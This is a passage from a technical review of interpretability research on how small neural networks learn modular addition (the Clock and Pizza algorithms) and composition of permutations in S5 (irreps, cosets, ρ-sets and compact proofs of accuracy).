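2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is
   cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the angle of the midpoint, which gives
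   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).
4. Score each candidate answer c with
   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Clock's score is cos(w(a+b−c)), so the two outputs differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle.

A 12-hour dial shows why the midpoint is useful. The four pairs below all add up to 4.

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
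|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 7 and 9 | 8 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, because 2 o'clock (60 degrees) and 8 o'clock (240 degrees) both move to 4 o'clock (120 degrees).

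The doubling doesn't require multiplying one input by the other. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An MLP can therefore easily carry out the Pizza algorithm. The Clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do.

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so an algorithm that uses only the midpoint can't distinguish them, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The Clock algorithm still works because it adds the angles. For 1 and 7, 30 degrees plus 210 degrees is 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite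 the factor is only 0.027. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are usually not almost opposite on another.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures. The first, *gradient symmetry*, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. Each gradient describes how the logit would respond to a small change in that embedding. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, changing either one has the same effect, so the gradients are equal. In the Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b, so the gradients generally differ.

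The second measure, *distance irrelevance*, is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the logit depends almost entirely on a − b, as expected under the Pizza algorithm.

| Measure | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
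| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

These figures identify Model A as the Pizza and Model B as the Clock, although one sentence in the paper swaps the labels.

Constant attention almost guarantees Model A's gradient symmetry, so we can infer little from the symmetry about what the model learned. The extra factor similarly comes from adding the embeddings first. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of waves in a and b at one frequency, with the same weights for both inputs, contains cos(w(a−b)/2) as a factor. This factor is therefore present in the summed embeddings whatever the neurons do next.

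They also reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared the logits with the two formulas. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weaker evidence for the Clock than it looks, because both formulas contain cos(w(a+b−c)). Logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly would still give the Clock formula a score of about 80%.

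The most convincing result comes from the same intervention, because the two algorithms predict different failures after it. With a single circle left, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

To see what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. The attention rate sets the mix, from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention, though some later work reverses the scale. Networks learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock, and after several attempts the researchers found a very wide network with ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza. Another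 network with ordinary attention looked like a Pizza early in training but lost the pattern later.

These comparisons cover only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had such embeddings. The other networks also added correctly, but their embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of them unexplained.

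### The MLP as a numerical integral

Zhong and colleagues had run Model A's MLP on every input and checked that it doubles the angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the MLP does this. They also used constant attention and the modulus 59, and their main network had 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22).

Almost every neuron in this network had one main frequency, the same in its input and output weights. Apart from the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which all neurons of a given frequency share, such a neuron receives cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), where φ is its phase. It applies the ReLU and adds a wave in c to the logits. The phase of this wave was almost exactly 2φ. This again follows Gromov's rule that the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, since both inputs here have phase φ.

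Yip and colleagues noticed that adding up such neurons resembles a standard way of estimating the area under a curve, which is to cover it with thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its position is the phase φ, its width is set by the size of the neuron's weights, and its height is the value of the curve at φ. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

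with φ running once round the circle from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs.

The integral doubles the angle from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b) because the ReLU produces a wave at twice the original frequency. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine leaves the sum of a constant, the original wave, this double-frequency wave, and smaller waves at higher even multiples. The output wave, cos(wc + 2φ), also completes two cycles as φ goes from 0 to 2π, so multiplying by it and integrating over φ keeps the double-frequency wave and cancels the rest.

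A real network has a limited number of rectangles, and they don't fit the curve perfectly. Yip and colleagues measured the error directly and derived a bound on it from the weights, using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. The bound also allows for phases that are not exactly doubled.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
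| Guaranteed upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are informative because they are below 1, the error that would result from replacing the integral with zero, but they are about ten times larger than the real errors. Their advantage is that their computation time grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of input pairs, which makes them a small example of a compact proof.

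The account fits many networks but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, apart from neurons whose largest component was constant. Of those 100 networks, 78 closely followed the doubled-phase relation at every key frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases. Even so, the actual errors stayed below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks.

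*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* supplies independent support. A ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the x/2 part cancels in the integral. If a network works this way, one should be able to replace its ReLUs after training, without losing accuracy, with any function that has an even part, meaning a part that stays the same when x changes sign. He, Wang and colleagues tested this in a network trained on addition modulo 23. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced the ReLU with |x|, x², x⁴ or eˣ. It fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³, which have no even part.

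The Pizza's weakness is also behind the weight that squaring neurons gave to the wrong answers 2a and 2b. Squaring turns the factor into cos²(w(a−b)/2), and

cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c)).

The three terms peak at a + b, 2a and 2b.

### A Pizza with the Clock's output

When Yip and colleagues compared the complete logits of their main network with the two formulas, the Clock explained more of the variance (98%) than the Pizza (86%), even though the network had constant attention and so could not have multiplied the inputs in its attention layer. When they kept only the contribution of the |x|/2 part of the ReLUs, the Pizza explained 99% and the Clock 85%.

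The difference came from a second, weaker frequency in each neuron. In about 84% of neurons across the networks, it was twice the main frequency. Neurons at frequency 12, for instance, also had some weight at 24. This second frequency adds a term to the logits proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)).

When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the term supports the right answer where the Pizza is weakest. On the 12-hour dial, doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 at the same point and 2 and 8 at another, so pairs that had shared one midpoint now have different ones. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same thing in Model A's embeddings and called it an accompanying pizza, though it had little effect on Model A's answers by the end of training.

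A fairly small correction changes how the output looks. If the second term is one third as strong as the first, the combined strength of the signal varies between 0.33 and 0.71, whereas the Pizza alone varies between 0 and 1. The Clock formula then explains 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula 89%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore not evidence that a network multiplies its inputs in the attention layer. This also matters for interpreting the original transformer, because its MLP had to do part of the multiplying.

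### The case for a single algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs are versions of one procedure. They start from the *simple neuron*, whose input is a wave in *a* plus a wave of the same frequency in *b*. They found that simple neurons fitted the first layer very well in networks with one to four layers and over a wide range of training settings, whether attention was constant, ordinary or absent.

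McCracken and colleagues next describe where such a neuron is active. A wave of frequency 11 on the numbers modulo 66 depends only on the remainder modulo 6, so it has the same value on the whole coset {0, 6, 12, …, 60}. There are no such cosets modulo 67, because 67 is prime. But a step of 6 moves the wave by only 1/67 of a cycle, so its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are 1, 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96. They call a run of numbers like this an *approximate coset*, and prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets and that neurons in later layers combine them.

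By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders for those factors determine the number. Take 91 = 7 × 13. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, those that leave 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17, ..., and those that leave 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36, .... Only 10 is on both lists. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar with approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies support. Frequencies 14 and 35 combined in this way in the p = 113 transformer.

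They also prove how many frequencies this takes. Suppose that a network's logits are an equally weighted sum of m cosines whose frequencies are drawn at random, for a modulus n. Then with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 raises the number needed only to eight. The number needed thus grows like log n, as does the largest number of factors that the exact theorem could use. In experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly like log n, for both prime and composite moduli.

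This partly explains why networks use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used all the available frequencies, as the margin theorem requires. Adding either an embedding table or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. They don't know why, and their theorem shows only that a handful is enough, not that training should stop there.

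Describing the neurons in terms of approximate cosets adds little to the finding that they are sinusoidal, because every sinusoidal neuron meets the definition, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. For example, a wave modulo 67 is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers, and that set counts as an approximate coset. Better evidence for the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem comes from modulus 66, where all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. But the networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that give no exact cosets, which is not how the exact theorem works.

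Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, address the Clock and the Pizza. They group the first-layer neurons by frequency and examine the shape their inputs trace as a and b vary. For simple neurons, this shape is either a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring). If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, the inputs fill the Pizza's two-dimensional disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus in four dimensions, which records the positions of a and b separately. The disc is a flattened version of the torus.

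The researchers downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues and applied PCA to one frequency group in each. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most. With constant and with ordinary attention, most of these pairs had a close to b, as expected if the phases are equal. A statistical distance between the distributions for the two attention types was about 0.02 to 0.03. In MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added, the neurons formed a torus, and their distance from either kind of transformer was about 0.17 to 0.21.

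Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in the shapes, which distinguishes a disc from a circle or a torus. In networks with up to three layers, the two kinds of attention gave nearly identical results, with mostly discs in the first layer and discs or circles after that. The researchers conclude that the two architectures have topologically and geometrically equivalent representations, and that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

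### What each side has shown

The evidence for a shared first layer is strong, and it includes one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had used to define the Clock. The claim that the Clock does not occur is weaker because it assumes simple neurons. A simple neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two, so the assumption itself rules out the Clock. The claim therefore depends on how well the assumption fits, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report some exceptions. In networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also contained a wave in a + b, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

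*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one neuron does not always settle on a single frequency during training, although its weights may still have Fourier structure. The margin theorem applies only to wide networks, so it does not cover this case.

The older measures still detect a difference between the two kinds of transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetry on every combination of a, b and c. The distance between the two groups was 0.78 on this measure and 0.21 on distance irrelevance, though the groups overlapped on both. Model B's accuracy still did not depend on a − b when its embedding was cut down to one frequency, a single circle. This cut removes the doubled frequency that can make a Pizza look like a Clock, so the result needs another explanation. Attention is the most likely one,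 since it is the only part that Model A lacked.

Some of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. Zhong and colleagues use the word for what a network does at one frequency, such as averaging two points or adding two angles. McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy, and they accept that Clocks and Pizzas may carry out that strategy in different ways. Both accounts can be right because they describe the network at different levels.

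In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make this dependence explicit. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they define an interpretation only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. All networks with the same outputs are equivalent if an interpretation may treat the whole network as a single step from input to output, but hardly any two are if it has to specify every internal value. They argue that a definition that doesn't depend on the level gives pathological results.

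Their method compares the internal representations of many variants of each network and gives a degree of similarity, where 1 means indistinguishable. They tested it on 600 transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 once. The transformers used six hand-written procedures, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, but only 0.01 against the counting ones. The Clock and the Pizza could be related like two of the sorting procedures, with similar outlines but different steps.

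An interchange intervention would be a more direct test of the narrower question of whether a particular network has added the angles before its MLP. On the 12-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, but 12 and 4 are farther apart than 1 and 3. The test would replace the activations that enter the MLP for 1 and 3 with those for 12 and 4. If attention has already added the angles, the logits should stay the same. If it has only averaged the points, the answer should still be 4, but its lead at that frequency should shrink to 58% of its original size, because the midpoint's distance from the center of the dial has fallen from 0.87 to 0.50 of the radius.

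## Permutation groups: three readings of the same network

The researchers who disagree about the Clock and the Pizza agree that waves are good coordinates for modular addition. For networks that learn to combine shuffles, researchers disagreed about the coordinates too. Three teams trained the same kind of network on S₅, the group of 120 shuffles of five objects, and arrived at three different explanations. All three found real patterns in the weights, but they disagreed about which pattern explains how the network gets its answers.

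The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to name their product ab, which means doing b first and then a. It has a separate embedding table for each input, because order matters, followed by one layer of ReLU neurons (128 in the first two studies) and a set of output weights. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, reduce all this to one formula. The logit for a candidate answer c is

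bias(c) + Σ outᵢ(c) ReLU[leftᵢ(a) + rightᵢ(b)],

with the sum running over the neurons. Each neuron thus amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, with one number per shuffle in each list. To explain the network, one has to describe these lists and show why the sum is largest when c = ab.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, described the lists in terms of irreps. S₅ has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their main network used only the sign irrep, which distinguishes even shuffles from odd ones, and the four-dimensional *standard* irrep, which is the S₅ counterpart of the two-dimensional irrep of S₃.

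Write ρ(g) for the matrix that an irrep assigns to the shuffle g, and c⁻¹ for the shuffle that undoes c. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that for each irrep it uses, the network does the following:

1. The embedding tables turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, the output weights compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

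The trace is largest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ then changes nothing. With the sign irrep, half of the candidates tie for the largest trace. The standard irrep has no such tie, because its trace is the number of objects a shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The score for c is therefore the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and any other answer misplaces at least two objects, so it scores at most 2. For addition modulo 113, step 3 gives 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case.

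Their evidence came from the logits, the weights, the neurons and ablations. The logits correlated at 0.77 with the traces of the standard irrep, at 0.51 with those of the sign irrep, and not at all with the others. Together the two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%.

The embedding tables used 17 of 120 possible independent directions. Sixteen span the standard irrep's block and one spans the sign irrep. Together, these directions accounted for almost all of the variance in both tables and 94% of the variance in the output weights.

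The neurons also divided by irrep, with 119 for the standard irrep, seven for the sign irrep and two never active. The entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) together explained 88% of the variance in the standard-irrep neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix ρ(ab) almost exactly from the activations.

The ablations had clear effects. For comparison, a uniform guess over the 120 answers has a loss of 4.79.

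| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sign irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove both irreps' traces from the logits | 7.60 |

The evidence is weakest for step 2. The entries of ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, against 39.6% for ρ(a) and 37.1% for ρ(b). This doesn't rule out the step, because a ReLU always passes on half of its input unchanged, and removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the activations did not change the loss. But Chughtai and colleagues did not show how a layer of ReLUs could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. Recovering ρ(ab) from the activations doesn't show this either. They seem to have looked for the matrix in the part of the activations that its own entries span,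 and linear combinations of any 16 independent functions from that span can produce the entries.

They repeated the analysis on seven groups, with transformers as well as this architecture. A few irreps always accounted for nearly all of the embeddings, but which ones depended on the random start. Over 50 runs on S₅, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers were puzzled that the networks learned the *sign-standard* irrep, which multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of the shuffle, less often than the standard irrep. The two have the same dimension, and sign-standard performs better for the same size of weights.

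### Sorting shuffles by cosets

Stander and colleagues copied this set-up and trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group of 720 permutations of six objects. They also saw that a few irreps dominated. But when they plotted individual neurons' values before the ReLU, the values fell into a few tight clusters, and the permutations in each cluster formed a coset of some subgroup.

To measure this for a list f and a subgroup H, they added up the variance of f within each coset of H and divided the sum by the variance of f over the whole group. The ratio is 0 if f is constant on every coset. For one neuron and a subgroup of 20 shuffles, the ratio fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to below 0.00001 after 130,000.

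They then tried every subgroup on every neuron (S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455) and kept the lowest value for each neuron. It was below 1 for more than 99.2% of the neurons, and below a millionth for the vast majority of those. Taking the lowest of 156 values makes a fairly low result more likely by chance, but chance would not produce a value as low as a millionth.

The simplest neurons track whether the shuffles a and b are even or odd. One of them adds 1 if a is even and −1 if a is odd, and does the opposite for b. Its input is 2 when a is even and b is odd, −2 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. A second neuron has the opposite signs, so one of the two is active exactly when ab is odd.

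Most other neurons track where particular objects go. The example that Stander and colleagues work through has these inputs:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left input if a moves the object in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right input if b moves the object in place 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose b moves the object in place 5 to place 2, which contributes −2. If a then moves that object from place 2 to place 1, it contributes 2 and the total is zero. Otherwise, the total is not zero. So the total is zero exactly when ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The 24 shuffles that do this form a coset of the subgroup that leaves place 5 alone, and also of the subgroup that leaves place 1 alone.

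Because of the ReLU, this neuron outputs zero for 15 of the 25 combinations of places, though only five of those 15 belong to the coset. A partner neuron with all the signs reversed is active for the other ten. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the logits of the shuffles in the coset relative to the rest. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and ruling out the 20 wrong ones leaves a single shuffle.

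Ablations supported this account. Removing every neuron with a coset measure of 1 or more left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅ and reduced it to 99% and 98% in the other two. The median network could lose its 24 least coset-like neurons and still get every pair right.

Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks to test predictions of the coset account. Reversing the sign of one input destroyed accuracy, but reversing both did no harm, since a sum of zero stays zero. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron can then detect its coset without a partner, and the mean loss did fall, from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The researchers saw no reason to expect these results from a network that multiplied matrices.

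### Why the earlier evidence fitted both accounts

Suppose the coset account is right. As with S₃, a function that depends only on where a shuffle sends one object is a constant plus a part in the standard irrep. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 average zero, so the constant is zero and both of the neuron's input lists lie entirely in the standard irrep. A network made of such neurons has embeddings that fill the 16 dimensions of that irrep, and it fails if those dimensions are removed.

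The logits would also look the same. If c gains a point for each coset, out of 25, that contains both c and ab, its score is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, which is 1 plus the trace of the standard irrep. The evidence from the logits, weights and ablations therefore can't distinguish cosets from matrix multiplication.

The two accounts are still not equivalent, because S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. For example, the function that marks the ten symmetries of a pentagon lies mostly in the two five-dimensional irreps, in equal parts. Stander and colleagues found neurons for this subgroup that concentrated on one of these two irreps or the other, depending on the run. They take this as a point in favour of cosets, since the neurons behave identically in either case. But they admit they can't explain why each group of neurons concentrates on a single irrep,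 when a function that is constant on cosets can mix several.

### Vectors that the shuffles permute

Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both patterns, which they call a *ρ-set*. It is a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. For example, the six matrices in the two-dimensional irrep of S₃ permute the three arrows that run from the origin to the corners of an equilateral triangle centred there. The standard irrep of S₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The vectors Wu and colleagues extracted from a network trained on S₄ formed a tetrahedron, and those from a network trained on the 60 even shuffles of five objects formed an icosahedron.

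Write v₁ to v₅ for the five vectors, d for another fixed vector, and a dot for the inner product. There is at least one neuron for every choice of i and j, and up to scale its three lists are

left(a) = vᵢ · ρ(a)d

right(b) = −d · ρ(b)vⱼ

out(c) = −vᵢ · ρ(c)vⱼ.

Let dₖ be the inner product of d with vₖ. The left input is dₖ if a moves the object in place k to place i, and the right input is −dₖ if b moves the object in place j to place k. When i = 1, j = 5 and d₁ to d₅ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is exactly the neuron that Stander and colleagues described. Its output weight is −0.8 for shuffles in the coset and 0.2 for all others.

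The new part of the account is how the neurons fit together. A neuron and its sign-reversed partner give an uneven signal. When ab is outside the coset, their combined activity can be 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on a and b, and the coset account does not guarantee that 25 uneven signals will add up to the right answer. In the ρ-set account, all the neurons in the group share the same five numbers. For the numbers above, the contributions from all 25 choices of i and j add up to

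8 − ½ Σ |d_s(k) − d_k|, where s = a⁻¹cb⁻¹,

with the sum running over the five places k. The shuffle s changes nothing exactly when c = ab, so the right answer scores 8. The nearest wrong answers score 6 and the worst scores −4. Since the formula depends on a, b and c only through s, the lead of 2 is the same for all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues call a network with this symmetry *bi-equivariant*.

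Lists of this form are sparse in one irrep because they are combinations of its matrix entries. They are also constant on cosets because the shuffles that leave vⱼ in place form a subgroup. Wu and colleagues prove the converse, that any single list with both properties must have this form. Both properties are needed, since the trace of the standard irrep is sparse in that irrep but not constant on cosets, and many functions that are constant on cosets mix several irreps.

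The ρ-sets also explain why networks preferred the standard irrep to the sign-standard one. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has five vectors, so a complete group needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the sign-standard irrep has ten, so a complete group needs 100 of the typical 128 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues' networks also learned the other irreps at rates that followed the size of each one's smallest ρ-set rather than its dimension.

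Later theory supports part of this account. He and colleagues proved a rank-one result for squaring neurons, which means that each of a neuron's lists has the form u · ρ(g)d for some vectors u and d. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes its own rank-one result as essentially equivalent to the claim about ρ-sets. That seems slightly too strong, because rank one does not restrict u, whereas Wu and colleagues observed that the vectors cluster into a finite set that the group permutes.

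### Explanations as compact proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by testing how much each one helped to prove that a network is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A *compact proof* uses an explanation of a network to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than trying every input. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the accuracy, which must hold even if the explanation is false. A bound of 0% is always valid but uninformative, while trying every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network.

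Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They found that understanding a network better led to shorter proofs, and that they could grade an explanation by how tight a guarantee it gave. The main obstacle was small, unstructured errors that accumulated through the calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations in this field, points out that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

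For the shuffles, the program takes four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the smallest lead that the right answer has in the idealised network.
3. It calculates from the weights how much the real network could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Because of bi-equivariance, step 2 needs to check only one pair instead of all 14,400. In the example above, the lead is always 2. If the real network could reduce it by at most 1.5, all its answers must be right. If the network could reduce it by up to 2.5, the program can't guarantee any of the answers, even though the network may never make a mistake.

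Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55% that fit the account | 91.7% | not given separately |

The 50.4% averages two groups of networks. About half had guarantees near 100%, with 45% of all the networks at 95% or more, and most of the rest had 0%. The 55% of networks that fit the account averaged 91.7%, which alone accounts for the 50.4%, so the others contributed essentially nothing. Wu and colleagues identified the networks that did not fit by inspecting their weights for specific departures from the account. The 91.7% therefore describes networks that the account is known to fit, and a new network has only about an even chance of being one of them.

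The 0% guarantee for cosets doesn't refute the coset account. All 100 networks had lists that were constant on cosets, but the account leaves many details unspecified, including the values that a neuron takes on each coset and most of the output weights, and the program has to assume the worst case for all of them. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, since turning an informal explanation into a program is itself an informal step. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof is clumsy.

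### Interventions that could not separate the accounts

Wu and colleagues also questioned the interventions that Stander and colleagues had relied on, and repeated them on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and {0}, so these networks cannot be sorting numbers by cosets.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
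| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embedding tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect, though the sizes of the effects differ, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time. Taking the absolute value also reduced the loss in the modulo 53 case, from 0.0711 to 0.0045.

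The two most striking results both follow from a cancellation. Each ReLU equals t/2 + |t|/2, where t is the neuron's input, and in a ρ-set network, as in modular addition, the t/2 parts cancel, so only |t|/2 affects the answer. Reversing both signs leaves |t| unchanged. Replacing the ReLU with |t| doubles the logits, which roughly squares a loss as small as two millionths. The drop to about 10⁻¹² or lower is therefore expected in any network where the t/2 parts cancel, whether or not it uses cosets.

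McCracken and colleagues think modular networks use approximate cosets, which they present as a link between cyclic and permutation groups. If they are right, the comparison is slightly less clear-cut, but the interventions still would not support exact cosets over approximate ones.

A more specific test would replace the five values that a single neuron assigns to its cosets with a different set that still cancels on its coset. Under the ρ-set account, all the neurons in a group share the same five values, so the right answer's lead should no longer be the same for every pair. Under the coset account, each neuron can have its own values, so little should change.

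### The networks that remain unexplained

In some of the unexplained networks, the neurons for a given irrep do not share one vector d, as this condition requires, although their vectors all lie in a plane. These networks tend to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests to Wu and colleagues that training got stuck at a poor solution. Other networks lack neurons for some choices of i and j. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular networks approximate an integral. The proof of bi-equivariance fails in both cases.

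Nobody appears to have worked out how these networks compute their answers. In the closest later work, *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) instead studied which directions a network needs in order to learn the task. They trained similar networks on S₅ while confining the embeddings and output weights to a chosen subspace.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Best test accuracy | Steps to 95% accuracy |
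|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 120 | 100% | 64,050 |
| All of one four-dimensional irrep's block | 16 | 100% | 150 |
| Half of that block | 8 | 23.4% | never |
| Random directions | 16 | 0.8% | never |
| Coset functions | 5 | 1.7% | never |
| Completed set of coset functions | 17 | 100% | 150 |

The failure of the five coset functions is consistent with the coset account of Stander and colleagues. Those five functions record only where a shuffle sends one object, and a network with only this information about each input can be right on at most one pair in 60, the 1.7% in the table. The coset account uses all 25 combinations of places, whose functions span 17 dimensions, one for the constant and 16 for the standard irrep. That matches the size of the completed set, which works perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that a whole irrep block is the right unit for describing what the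 network must represent, but it doesn't favor any of the three explanations, because the block contains everything each of them needs.

Unrestricted networks also moved towards the same block. After training, the median network had 90.5% of its embedding weight (measured by squared size) in the standard irrep's 16 dimensions, up from about 13% at the start. All 20 runs settled on the standard irrep rather than the sign-standard one, and Jeong and colleagues list the reason as unknown. Wu and colleagues counted 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the sign-standard one, which would be a plausible reason, though a modest head start for the sign-standard irrep was enough to reverse the outcome.

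Eight of the 20 networks ended with only 33% to 57% of their embedding weight in the block, yet still answered every kind of pair correctly. An explanation of those networks based only on the standard irrep would leave out roughly half of their embedding weight.

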